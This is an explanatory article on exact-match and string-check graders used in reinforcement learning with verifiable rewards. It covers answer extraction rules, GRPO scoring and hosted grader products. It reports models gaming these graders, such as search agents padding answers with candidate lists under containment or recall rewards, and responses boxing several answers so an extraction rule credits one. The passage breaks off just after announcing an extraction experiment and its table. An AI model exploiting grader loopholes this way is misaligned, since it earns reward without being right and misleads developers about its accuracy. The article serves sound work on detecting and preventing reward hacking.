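# Answer-extraction and string-matching loopholes in exact-match reinforcement graders

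## How an exact-match grader turns an answer into a reward

An exact-match grader is a short program that scores a language model's answers during training. It compares each answer with a stored correct one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Many developers rely on these programs to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The programs take almost no compute to run, and a programmer can read one in a minute. However, they give some wrong answers a 1 and some correct answers a 0.

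In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. No simple program can compute how helpful a piece of advice is, so for tasks like that developers usually train a second neural network, a reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. But a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem with one known answer. Training on rewards of this sort is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checking program may run computer code against tests, or it may compare a string, a number or a formula with the reference answer, the correct answer stored with the question. Research papers often call the program a verifier, while companies that sell training as a service call it a grader.

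### From response to reward

Suppose a training question asks how many pencils remain after a school buys 104 boxes of 12 and gives away 8. The training data pair the question with its reference answer, the string 1240. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a few hundred words of working and finishes with \boxed{1,240}. In LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics, that command draws a frame around its contents. Developers ask models to put the final answer inside it so that a program can find the answer without reading the rest.

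Four steps lie between this response and its reward. Extraction picks out the text to grade, here the contents of the box. Normalisation rewrites that text into a standard form, for example by deleting commas and spaces. Comparison sets the result against the reference answer, and the outcome becomes a reward of 1 or 0. In the programming language Python the whole grader fits in a few lines:

```python
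def grade(response, reference):
    box = re.search(r"\\boxed\{([^{}]*)\}", response)            # extraction
    if box is None:
        return 0
    answer = box.group(1).replace(",", "").replace(" ", "")     # normalisation
    return 1 if answer == reference else 0                      # comparison, reward
```

The model's "1,240" becomes "1240", the strings match, and the response earns 1. Without the instruction that deletes commas, the same response would earn 0. Even with that instruction, a response that ends in \boxed{1240.} earns 0 because normalisation does not remove the full stop. A response that states 1240 in an ordinary sentence without the box also earns 0, because extraction returns nothing. A response full of nonsense that ends in \boxed{1240} earns 1, because the grader compares only the contents of the box.

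### Scoring a rollout against its group

A bare 1 or 0 does not settle how strongly the training algorithm should push the model towards or away from a response. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), settles it by comparing several responses to the same question. Researchers proposed it in 2024 as a simpler and cheaper alternative to an older method, and it became widely known through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sets out the procedure. For each question the policy produces a group of rollouts, a rollout being one complete response. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per step, so each update drew on 512 responses. The grader scores every rollout, and GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

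advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group has eight rollouts and the grader gives three of them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each rewarded rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about +1.29, and each of the other five gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about −0.77. These figures use the population standard deviation. Code that divides by seven instead of eight in the variance gives +1.21 and −0.72. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so GRPO can only raise the probability of some responses while lowering that of others.

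If a share p of the group earns the reward, the formula reduces to +√((1 − p)/p) for a rewarded rollout and −√(p/(1 − p)) for an unrewarded one. A single success among eight gets +2.65, and the other seven rollouts get −0.38 each. Rarer successes get a larger push, which makes sense when the success is real. But on a question too hard for the model, the first rollout to earn a 1 by accident or by a trick also gets the largest push possible for a group of that size. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the question contributes nothing to the update.

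The update multiplies each response's advantage by the ratio of the new model's probability of writing that response to the old model's. The objective improves when the new model raises the probability of a response with a positive advantage or lowers the probability of one with a negative advantage. A limit on the ratio and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model keep it from changing too much at once. The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so the update reinforces whatever answer the grader accepts, along with the working, layout and phrasing that came with it.

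### False positives and false negatives

A grader that gives a reward of 1 or 0 can err only by rewarding a wrong response (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). The table sorts the eight rollouts above, assuming the grader made one error of each kind.

| | Response is correct | Response is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader pays 1 | true positive: 2 rollouts | false positive: 1 rollout |
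| Grader pays 0 | false negative: 1 rollout | true negative: 4 rollouts |

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 2 out of 3. Recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, also 2 out of 3 because it rejected one of the three correct responses. A perfect grader would also have accepted three responses, so the mean reward would still have been 0.375, and a developer who watched only that average would not notice the errors. However, the accepted wrong response receives +1.29 instead of −0.77, and the rejected correct response receives −0.77 instead of +1.29.

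Both figures depend on the responses being graded as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader accepts every correct response and one in twenty wrong ones. If half of the model's responses are correct, the grader's precision is about 95 per cent. If only a tenth are correct, its precision falls to about 69 per cent because it grades more wrong responses. A larger share of rewards therefore goes to wrong responses on hard questions, and a precision figure measured on one model's responses may not hold for another model, or for the same model later in training.

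### Why developers chose rules

DeepSeek used rules to grade mathematics, code and logic, although it used learned reward models elsewhere in the same project to score responses for helpfulness and safety. It explained that neural reward models are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Reward hacking means earning the reward without accomplishing what the reward was meant to measure, for example by writing in a style that a learned reward model happens to score highly. DeepSeek added that retraining these models takes a great deal of computing power and complicates the whole process. It saw no way to avoid them for general conversation, but it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, because it found that longer exposure may lead to reward hacking.

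The reward for the model's first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had two parts of equal weight. One was for a correct answer, which in mathematics had to be in a prescribed format such as a box. The other was for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent with this reward and no prior training on worked examples written by people. Results like this gave other developers good reason to copy the method.

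Fluent prose cannot raise a score based on string comparison, and anyone can inspect the rule for weaknesses before training starts. But the rule does not change during training, so any gap in it stays open throughout. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and any of the millions of responses a model produces over a run of that length may trigger the gap. Rules also restrict training to questions with short answers in a predictable form, and even then they reject many correct answers written in an unexpected way.

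### String checks as a product

Companies outside the large laboratories mostly meet these graders through hosted reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer uploads questions with reference answers and defines a grader, and the provider runs the loop of sampling, grading and updating on one of its own models. The simplest grader on offer needs no programming. OpenAI's *Graders* describes it under the name "string check": the customer names an input (usually something from the model's response), a reference (usually a field from the training data) and one of four operations. A grader for a quiz on capital cities could look like this:

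```json
{ "type": "string_check", "operation": "ilike", "name": "capital",
  "reference": "{{item.capital}}", "input": "{{sample.output_text}}" }
```

The service fills in the placeholders in double braces for each question and each response. The operation eq returns 1 when the input equals the reference, and ne returns 1 when it does not. The operations like and ilike return 1 when the reference appears anywhere in the input, and ilike also ignores capitalization. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide for customers who train OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, has the same four operations with the same meanings. With the reference answer "Paris", the operations score four possible outputs as follows.

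| Model's output | eq | ne | like | ilike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| paris | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The capital is Paris. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| London | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The eq operation wrongly gives no reward to a correct answer written as a full sentence. The ilike operation rewards that answer, but it also wrongly rewards an output that lists Paris among several other cities.

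A string check can ignore case but does no other normalisation, and it extracts an answer only if the customer sets that up. Customers usually do this by making the model reply in JSON, a format of named fields, and pointing the grader at one field. In a worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of the reward comes from an eq check on a field called "compliant", whose value must be "yes", "no" or "needs review", and the other half comes from a second language model that grades a written explanation. Without such a field, the check runs on the entire response, as in a sample job from Microsoft's April recommendations (Microsoft, 2026), which uses eq to compare the full output with the reference answer. The sample data ask for the capital of France and instruct the model only to reply as accurately as possible.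 A model that answered in a sentence would earn 0 until training had taught it to write only the city's name.

The providers know about some of these problems. OpenAI warns that an eq check on the arguments of a software call tends to under-reward the model when it writes 1 where the reference has 1.0, or abbreviates the name of a state, and it suggests a similarity score or a language model as the grader instead. It also asks customers to make their tasks "guess-proof", since a lucky guess rewards faulty reasoning, and proposes more answer classes or open-ended questions. That advice is hard to combine with exact matching. The more open the question, the more ways there are to write a correct answer, and the more of them a string comparison will refuse. (OpenAI's own security example, with three possible labels, is quite easy to guess.)

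OpenAI recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, rather than a pass-or-fail grade. Microsoft tells customers to use the simplest grader that works, which for a number or a multiple-choice letter means a string match. Microsoft's position is more convincing when the answer is a single letter, and less so when the answer has more than one reasonable spelling. Microsoft also advises customers to suspect reward hacking when the average rewards on training and validation questions diverge. This test can miss a trick that works on every question, because the same grader produces both averages and the trick would raise them together. The April recommendation to read the model's actual outputs during training is safer.

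### Which services remain open

By December 2026 the best-known of these services, OpenAI's, had almost closed. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI told customers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and from that day organisations that had never used it could not start. On 2 July it cut off those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Reinforcement jobs probably ended sooner, because OpenAI offered them only on o4-mini, which its *Deprecations* page listed for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By mid-November o4-mini no longer appeared among the upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that it shut down on schedule.

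Microsoft has kept its version of reinforcement fine-tuning, which covers o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5, going for longer. Its retirement schedule, as published by June, set o4-mini's retirement for 16 October 2026, but existing customers can keep training the model until at least 16 April 2027. Those customers can still use the string check with its four operations.

*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had extended reinforcement fine-tuning on its Bedrock platform to open-weight models in February 2026. According to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the method is GRPO, which learns from differences in score within a group of answers to the same prompt. This fits AWS's advice that customers should start with supervised training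 if the untrained model always scores 0, and that reinforcement may be unnecessary if it already scores above 95 per cent. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* explains that customers write their own reward function, which receives the conversation and the reference answer and returns a score, rather than choosing from a menu of string operations. For Amazon's own Nova models, AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* provides a template for mathematics with known answers. AWS asks customers to keep their scores "non-exploitable", which leaves whoever writes the function responsible for extraction, normalisation and comparison, and for any mistakes in them.

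## Listing several candidate answers

Listing means putting several candidates into the graded text so that one of them may match. For example, the output "Paris, Lyon, Marseille" passes the ilike check on capital cities. Hedging qualifies a single answer so that it fits more than one possible reference. If a question asks for a director's year of birth, "1909 (some sources give 1911)" passes a containment check whether the stored answer is 1909 or 1911.

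A list of candidate answers can earn a reward without any knowledge of the correct one. A containment check looks for the reference answer as a run of characters in the output, so "0123456789" earns a reward on every question whose answer is a single digit. More commonly, a model has some information about the answer and can output either its best guess alone or several likely answers. Which option earns more reward depends on the check.

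### What a list earns

Suppose a question asks which city hosted a society's first congress, and the model has a 0.40 chance of being right if it answers Vienna, 0.20 for Prague, 0.15 for Budapest, 0.10 for Zagreb and 0.05 for Trieste. The remaining 0.10 covers all other cities.

Strict equality is the test behind eq, and containment is the test behind like and ilike. Token recall pays the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Token F1 also takes account of precision, here the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and works out as

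F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

A list of k one-word candidates that includes the one-word reference has a token F1 of 2/(k + 1), because the two share one word. The expected reward is this score multiplied by the chance that the list includes the right city. Token recall gives the same reward as containment here because the reference is a single word.

| Answer | Strict equality | Containment or token recall | Token F1 |
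|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Vienna, Prague | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Vienna, Prague, Budapest | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| the same and Zagreb | 0 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| the same and Trieste | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Under containment, each extra city adds its full probability of being correct to the expected reward without penalty, so the complete list more than doubles that reward. Even a model that is 95 per cent sure of Vienna gains by adding Prague.

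Under F1 the first two rows tie because Prague is half as likely as Vienna. Naming two cities gives an expected F1 of (p₁ + p₂) × 2/3, which exceeds p₁ when p₂ is more than half of p₁. In general, adding a candidate raises the expected F1 if its probability exceeds S/(k + 1), where S is the combined probability of the k candidates already listed. Budapest's probability would have to exceed 0.60/3 = 0.20, but it is only 0.15.

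If the five cities each had a 0.18 chance of being correct, a single guess would earn 0.18 on average and the full list 0.30. F1 therefore weakens the incentive to list answers without removing it, and the remaining incentive is strongest when the candidates are about equally likely. Under F1, a list of one-word candidates always earns less than twice the average reward of the best single guess, while containment can multiply that reward by the number of candidates.

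Connecting words also affect the score. "Vienna or Prague" has three words and scores 0.5 if either city is right, so at best it ties with the single guess on average. Only the bare list "Vienna, Prague" can beat it.

Listing two answers helps in fewer cases when the reference is longer, because a wrong guess that shares words with the reference already earns partial credit. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answered "June 3, 1943" when the reference was "2 June 1943" and got an F1 of 0.67 for the wrong date. An agent could instead write "2 3 June 1943" and score 6/7, about 0.86, whichever date was right. If only those two dates are possible, listing both has a higher expected score than choosing the likelier one when the less likely date is more than three-quarters as likely as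 the other.

Training can reinforce listing without the model calculating any of these odds. If every other rollout in the group gives a single wrong city, a containment check rewards only the rollout that lists the right city among several, and GRPO reinforces that rollout strongly because it is the group's only success.

### Search agents that learned to pad their answers

Researchers have seen search agents list several candidate answers. These agents are language models trained to query a search engine, read the results and give a short answer. The reference answers are mostly names, dates and places, and the graders compare their words with those in the agent's answer.

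Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, trained such agents at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, replacing the search engine with a second language model to save money. In preliminary experiments with a reward they call exact match, the policy tended to write "excessively long answers to increase the chance of including the correct answer". They switched to token F1 and used it for all the reinforcement learning methods they compared. Their brief remark gives no figure for how long the answers became.

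In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), a second team at the same laboratory, pre-trained agents to fill in blanks in Wikipedia passages using a search tool, then trained them on ordinary questions. Half of the reward was for the correct format and half for the answer. They tried three versions of the answer reward on a model with 7 billion parameters.

Under token recall, the model added a lot of irrelevant information to its answers, which became much longer. The team then subtracted a penalty for length:

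answer reward = token recall − 0.2 × min(max(log₂(answer length ÷ (8 × reference length)), 0), 4)

The answers became much shorter, but the team observed that the model still listed candidates within the limit. This is unsurprising because the penalty is zero until the answer is eight times as long as the reference. For a one-word reference, the model can list all five cities without penalty and still score 0.90. The penalty is 0.2 at sixteen words and 0.4 at thirty-two, and it never exceeds 0.8. Even an enormous answer that includes the reference therefore scores 0.2, while a short wrong answer scores 0. A longer reference allows a longer list, so if the reference is a three-word name, the model can write eight three-word names without penalty.

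Their third version replaced the rule with a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged whether the answer agreed with the reference and gave 0 or 1. The policy trained this way beat the other two by 34.71 and 19.48 points, and the team adopted it. However, a Qwen 72B judge also scored that comparison, so the winning policy was evaluated on much the same criterion it had been trained on. The finding that answers grew longer under token recall is firmer because it does not depend on a judge. It also casts a little doubt on the paper's main results, which compare systems by token recall.

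The hosted `like` and `ilike` checks have the same weakness on free-text answers. But the runs described here all come from research on search agents, so a customer can't use them to predict whether or how quickly a hosted model would learn to list several answers.

### What "exact match" meant

Sun and colleagues' account is puzzling because they define exact match as strict equality when they describe how they evaluated their agents. The normalised prediction must be identical to one of the normalised reference answers, so a longer answer cannot be rewarded for including the reference, since any extra word breaks the match. Storing several references for a question would not make a list of cities match, because the list equals none of them.

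So the definition and the observation cannot both describe the same function. Most likely, the reward in those early experiments was a containment check that was called exact match. Question-answering researchers use both checks, and the names are easy to confuse because strict equality is called "exact match" and containment is sometimes called "cover exact match". A policy can drift towards longer answers for other reasons, but under strict equality the drift would have lowered its reward, and Sun and colleagues' explanation would make no sense.

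*LeTS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim, choosing F1 for its own search agent because exact match metrics "are known to induce reward hacking behaviors". It cites R1-Searcher, a search agent from March 2025 whose developers had compared strict equality, containment and F1 as rewards. That comparison does not support the claim, because strict equality made R1-Searcher's responses shorter and the reward hacking arose under containment. *LeTS* also still uses exact match to pick out the successful rollouts that serve as models for the unsuccessful ones.

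Because of this confusion, a developer who reads that exact match causes padding may abandon the one check in the table that gives no reward for a list. If answers grow longer under a reward called exact match, the first thing to check is the line of code that does the comparison. In Python, `answer == reference` tests strict equality, while `reference in answer` tests containment.

### The price of strict equality

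Strict equality also has drawbacks, and the best evidence on them comes from a small model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue, whose questions each require two to four linked facts. They compared three rewards: strict equality, token F1, and token F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. They trained with each reward on three random seeds, keeping everything else the same, then tested the checkpoints on 51,713 questions from seven collections.

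Before training, the model matched the reference exactly on an average of 9.2 per cent of questions across the seven collections. The table shows the averages for the best checkpoints in the first 180 steps, the longest stretch that all nine runs completed.

| Training reward | Answer equals a reference | Answer contains a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| Token F1 | 30.5% | 37.0% |
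| Token F1 with format floor | 30.7% | 35.3% |

Strict equality came last with all three seeds, even on the measure it directly rewards. If the choice of reward made no difference, it would come last all three times with probability 1/27, about 0.037. The result is only suggestive. The model was very small, and the team chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which it reports results, which inflates all the figures. One of the strict-equality runs also recovered to 31.8 per cent when training continued to step 310.

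They suggest that strict equality leaves too many groups without a single reward, and such groups provide no learning signal for GRPO. Early in training, fewer than 5 per cent of rollouts matched exactly, and the team sampled five per question. If each rollout had a 5 per cent chance of success, 77 per cent of groups (0.95 to the fifth power) would contain no success. Real questions vary in difficulty, which raises that share further. F1 avoids much of this problem because it can rank wrong answers by how many words they share with the reference. The team did not record how much rewards varied within groups, so this remains a hypothesis, and sampling more rollouts per question might work as well as a softer reward.

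Much of the deficit came from responses that never reached an answer. On the harder questions, the strict-equality runs failed to finish 22.8 per cent of their rollouts, compared with 12.7 per cent for F1 and 5.0 per cent for F1 with the floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the strict-equality runs gave the most exact answers.

The table also shows that 6.5 per cent of answers contained a reference without being equal to it after training with plain F1, compared with 2.9 per cent after training with strict equality and 5.4 per cent for the untrained model. Some of these longer answers may be lists, and others are probably harmless, such as a full name where the reference has only a surname. F1 seems to have left the model's wordiness roughly unchanged, while strict equality reduced it. F1 produced nothing like the runaway padding that Wu and colleagues saw under token recall.

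Evidence from larger models is mixed. R1-Searcher's comparison, a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, also favoured F1 over strict equality. But Jayadas and colleagues describe another study, with models of 3 billion parameters and more, in which plain F1 did worse because the policy stopped giving final answers. F1 beat strict equality there only after the researchers added a penalty on the agent's actions. No one yet knows why only some runs collapse this way.

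### Rules against lists

Besides tolerating short lists, F1 gives partial credit to wrong answers that resemble the right one. Wan and colleagues compared F1 scores with a language model's verdicts on 1,176 answers and found that a director's birthday off by two years still scored 0.67. A list of two cities, one of them correct, also scores 0.67. Because both answers earn the same partial reward, training on F1 cannot teach the model to prefer one over the other.

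They replaced F1 with verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a cheap model, and their agent improved substantially. Their evaluation also used a Gemini model, which raises the same worry as in Wu and colleagues' comparison. The worry is smaller here because the team checked 100 of the evaluator's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement, and because rewards from OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano worked about as well. This approach uses the kind of neural reward that DeepSeek avoided for reasoning tasks.

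A developer who wants to keep a rule-based grader can divide the containment reward by the number of candidates. A list's expected reward is then the average of its candidates' probabilities of being correct, which cannot exceed the probability of the best one, so listing is never better than giving the best candidate alone. However, the program must count the candidates, and it can't reliably do so by looking for commas or the word "and", because some correct answers contain them. One of Wan and colleagues' test questions asks which African flags share a mathematical property with Denmark's, and the reference is "Benin and Madagascar". A rule that treated "and" as a sign of guessing would penalise this correct answer.

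Squaring the F1 score discourages lists without requiring the grader to count candidates. For one-word references, a list of k candidates that includes the answer would then score 4/(k + 1)². Even if all k were equally likely, the list would earn on average 4k/(k + 1)² times as much as a single guess, which is less than 1 for any list of two or more. But squaring also penalizes correct answers with a few extra words. If the reference is "Vienna", "City of Vienna" scores 0.5 under F1 and 0.25 after squaring.

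Multiple-choice questions almost eliminate this problem because the program knows every allowed answer and can require a single one. A sample grader in NVIDIA's *equivalence match* looks for the word "answer", a colon and a single capital letter, then compares that letter with the reference. It reads "Answer: B, C or D" as B, so listing extra letters doesn't help. NVIDIA also advises against comparing an entire free-form response when its reasoning or formatting may vary. Single-answer rules still depend on correct extraction, however, and a response can still list several candidates by putting each in its own box.

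It also helps to evaluate a policy with a different check from the one used for its reward. Sun and colleagues trained on F1 but reported strict equality, under which any list scores zero. If a policy has learned to list candidate answers, its training reward will rise while its strict score stalls or falls. A gap between containment and strict-equality scores, as in Jayadas and colleagues' figures, is another warning sign that is easy to check. Reading a sample of the longest answers will usually show whether the extra words are candidates or padding.

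### Lists that the grader asks for

Listing several answers is sometimes legitimate. A doctor who suspects appendicitis but cannot rule out a kidney stone should name both, and two plausible cities are more useful to a reader than one confident mistake. Strict equality discourages such answers because it gives "Vienna" an expected reward of 0.40 and "probably Vienna, possibly Prague" a reward of 0. This trains a model to state guesses as if they were facts.

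Some scorers openly accepted several answers long before reinforcement learning was applied to language models. TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, accepted up to five ranked answers per question when it tested question-answering systems in 1999. According to NIST's *Explanation of QA Results*, each question earned the reciprocal of the rank of the first correct answer, so 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and 0 if none of the five was right. Under this rule, listing all five cities in order of probability would earn 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.01, or 0.585 on average. Filling all five places gave no system an unfair advantage, since every system could do it and the order of the answers still affected the score. NIST also computed median scores separately for answers of up to 50 bytes and up to 250 bytes, which kept systems from competing on length.

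*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, March 2026) brought the idea into training. (The version at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning is called *Escaping the Mode*.) The prompt asks the model for a fixed number of distinct answers, each in its own labelled field, and the reward is the number of correct answers. A separate format reward requires the answers to differ from one another. With one correct answer and three slots, the expected reward for our cities is 0.75, the same as a containment check gives for those three. Here, though, the developer chose the number of slots, and everyone who reads the score knows that it measures success in three attempts.

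A second version also requires a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. It subtracts from the reward the average squared gap between the confidences and the outcomes, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. When only one answer can be right, the confidences may add up to no more than 1. A model that reported its true probabilities for Vienna, Prague and Budapest would lose about 0.18 on average and keep 0.57, while one that put all its confidence on Vienna would lose about 0.32 and keep 0.43. The reward therefore favours lists that accurately show how sure the model is.

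The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. One task was medical diagnosis, where each patient had several acceptable conditions and the grader checked answers against them by exact string match. Another task used questions that were missing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them, which the researchers had removed. They compared the model with one trained in the usual way to give a single answer, which they sampled three times to get a set of answers.

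| Task | Training | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of one chosen answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | single answer | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | set of three | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Questions with missing paragraphs | single answer | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| Questions with missing paragraphs | set of three | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |

The model trained to give a set of answers found more correct answers with less text. On diagnosis, however, its first answer was correct 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an answer from the ordinary model. A doctor looking for conditions to rule out might accept that lower accuracy, but a developer who needs one best answer would have reason to hesitate.

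The same three cities can therefore be an honest report or a loophole, and the text alone does not show which. The list is honest if the question allowed several answers and the score counts them as several, but it is a loophole if the question asked for one and the grader records a 1, which the developer will read as a correct answer. Comparing responses across questions is more informative than examining any single response. Honest lists should get longer when evidence is missing and shrink to one entry when the evidence is clear, whereas containment rewards a list whenever the model is less than certain. Puri and colleagues' method of deleting paragraphs would be a good test of this. If a search agent lists as many candidates with the decisive paragraph as without it, the list is probably more a response to the grader than a sign of doubt.

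## Which part of the response gets graded

A response can also contain more than one candidate answer, such as one halfway down and another at the end. Its score of 1 or 0 then depends on the extraction rule.

Most developers use one of five extraction rules. A first-match rule searches the response for a pattern, such as a box, and takes the first match. Python's `re.search` works this way, so the short grader for the pencil question reads only the first box. A last-box rule takes the final box. A tag rule takes the text between the opening and closing tags that the model is instructed to put around its answer. A last-number rule takes the last number in the response and needs no marker. An any-match rule collects several candidates and gives a reward if any of them matches the reference.

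Suppose a model ends its working with "The answer is `\boxed{12}`. On reflection it may be `\boxed{15}`". The table adds two less common rules to the five.

| Extraction rule | Text extracted | Reward if reference is 12 | Reward if reference is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match (box) | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Last box | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Last number | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Text inside answer tags | nothing | 0 | 0 |
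| Any match among the boxes | 12 and 15 | 1 | 1 |
| All boxes merged into one answer | the pair 12, 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one box allowed | nothing | 0 | 0 |

Only the any-match rule rewards this response under both references, which restores the incentive to list candidates. Under the first-match, last-box and last-number rules, the response is as likely to be rewarded as one that gave only the extracted answer, so the extra box gives no advantage on average. But these rules still give an undecided response full reward whenever the extracted answer is correct, and the training log records the same 1 as for a firm answer.

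The first-match rule works poorly for reasoning models, which often check their work and change their answers. Here it grades the abandoned 12 instead of the corrected 15. The last-box rule grades the 15, but it would do the same if the model were only guessing again. The last-number rule gives the same result here only because no number follows the second box. If the model added "because 3 crates were empty", that rule would extract 3.

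### Two boxes in practice

Several training libraries check mathematics answers with *Math-Verify*, an open-source grader from Hugging Face. According to its release notes, versions before 0.4.1 merged separate boxed answers even when nothing connected them. In the notes' example, a model boxes 1, writes "ahhh no it's" and boxes 2, and the library reads the answer as the pair 1, 2. A model that corrected itself this way would therefore have failed against the reference 2 and passed against a reference that listed both numbers. Later releases changed the treatment of multiple boxes twice more, so the same response may receive a different reward after an upgrade.

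Merging boxed answers is sometimes useful. If a quadratic equation has the solutions −2 and 3, a response may box each one separately, and a grader that keeps only the last box would check only 3.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *Math-Verify*, an index page that reproduces the library's documentation, the program tries its extraction patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the loosest. If a pattern matches several times, the program starts with the last match and returns the first one it can convert into a mathematical expression. By that description, if the final box is garbled, the program can fall back on an earlier box or a looser pattern and grade an answer that the model had already abandoned. For training, the documentation recommends turning off the repair of malformed LaTeX, because "we want to enforce that it produces a fully valid LaTeX answer".

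The grader in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) comes from verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. It keeps only the last 300 characters of the response, finds the last "Answer:" in them and grades the rest of that line. The undecided response above contains "answer is" but no colon, so it earns 0 under either reference answer. A correct answer also earns 0 if the model then explains it for 300 more characters.

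This code's cleanup of the line is in effect another extraction rule. It keeps the text after the last equals sign, then the text between the first two dollar signs, which mark the start and end of a formula in LaTeX. "Answer: $12$ or $15$" therefore becomes 12 and earns a reward if the reference is 12, while "Answer: x = 12 or x = 15" becomes 15. A policy could give two answers to every question in either style and lose no reward, as long as it put its best guess in the position the code keeps.

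A strict option in the same file reads only the last box in the final 100 characters. It counts opening and closing braces until they balance, so it can read `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, which the pencil grader's pattern doesn't match. But `\boxed{` and its closing brace use eight characters, so no answer longer than 92 characters fits in the window. According to a comment in the code, the longest answer in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, is 159 characters.

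GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, marks its answers with four hash signs, and verl's grader looks for the same marker in the policy's response. The strict mode, as adapted by the training toolkit Oumi, collects every number that follows the four signs and keeps the last. Its pattern accepts digits, commas and full stops, so `#### 12.` at the end of a sentence fails in the same way as `\boxed{1240.}` did in the pencils example. It also deletes commas, which turns `#### 12,15` into 1215. A flexible mode, as XTuner describes it in its own GSM8K grader, takes the last number in the response.

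A helper function can change which box gets graded without anyone noticing. The grader in MaxEnt-GRPO's *Source code for maxent_grpo.rewards.basic* returns the last box, but the same file has a function that cuts a response off just after its first box. If a developer applies that function before grading, only the first box remains, and the undecided response is graded as 12.

Extraction can also fail on the reference answer. In March 2025, a contributor to Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, pointed out on GitHub that its accuracy reward defaulted to 1 when the program could not parse the reference answer. Because every response to such a question earned the same reward, the question added nothing to the GRPO update, but it raised the reported average reward. According to TRL's documentation on Mintlify, the current accuracy reward in that library, also from Hugging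 Face, returns no score in this case, so the trainer can skip the question.

### How far the choice moves a score

*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, reports that models often ignored the answer format on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, even after seeing worked examples of it. The developers had been looking for one fixed closing sentence. They switched to a "flex" scheme that also tries the last answer in a second set format and the text between the last two dollar signs. This sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points.

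That is large compared with the gains from training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7 per cent and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 62.3 to 63.0 per cent, with flex extraction used for all four scores. A comparison between two models can therefore mean little if each team used its own extractor.

The developers also used flex extraction in the training reward for MATH, and took the last number as the answer for GSM8K. Using several extraction routes is safer in an evaluation than in a reward, because a model under evaluation has not adapted to them. If the program accepts a match from any route, a policy could put a different candidate answer in each place, whereas a program that stops at the first route that returns something still gets one answer per response.

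For multiple-choice questions, *Tulu 3* describes a longer chain of fallbacks. The program looks for the exact sentence the prompt requested, then for looser phrases such as "answer is", then for the last letter in parentheses, and finally for the last capital letter standing alone. MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks, has ten options, A to J, so a response that ends "I cannot decide" would presumably count as choosing option I.

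A small 2026 experiment tested three extractors. One researcher asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, to put its final answer inside answer tags, and sampled 500 of its responses to GSM8K questions. A stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the answer each response settled on. It agreed with the researcher's own labels on 48 of 50 responses, and the two disagreements were errors in the labels. The lenient extractor in the table checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response.

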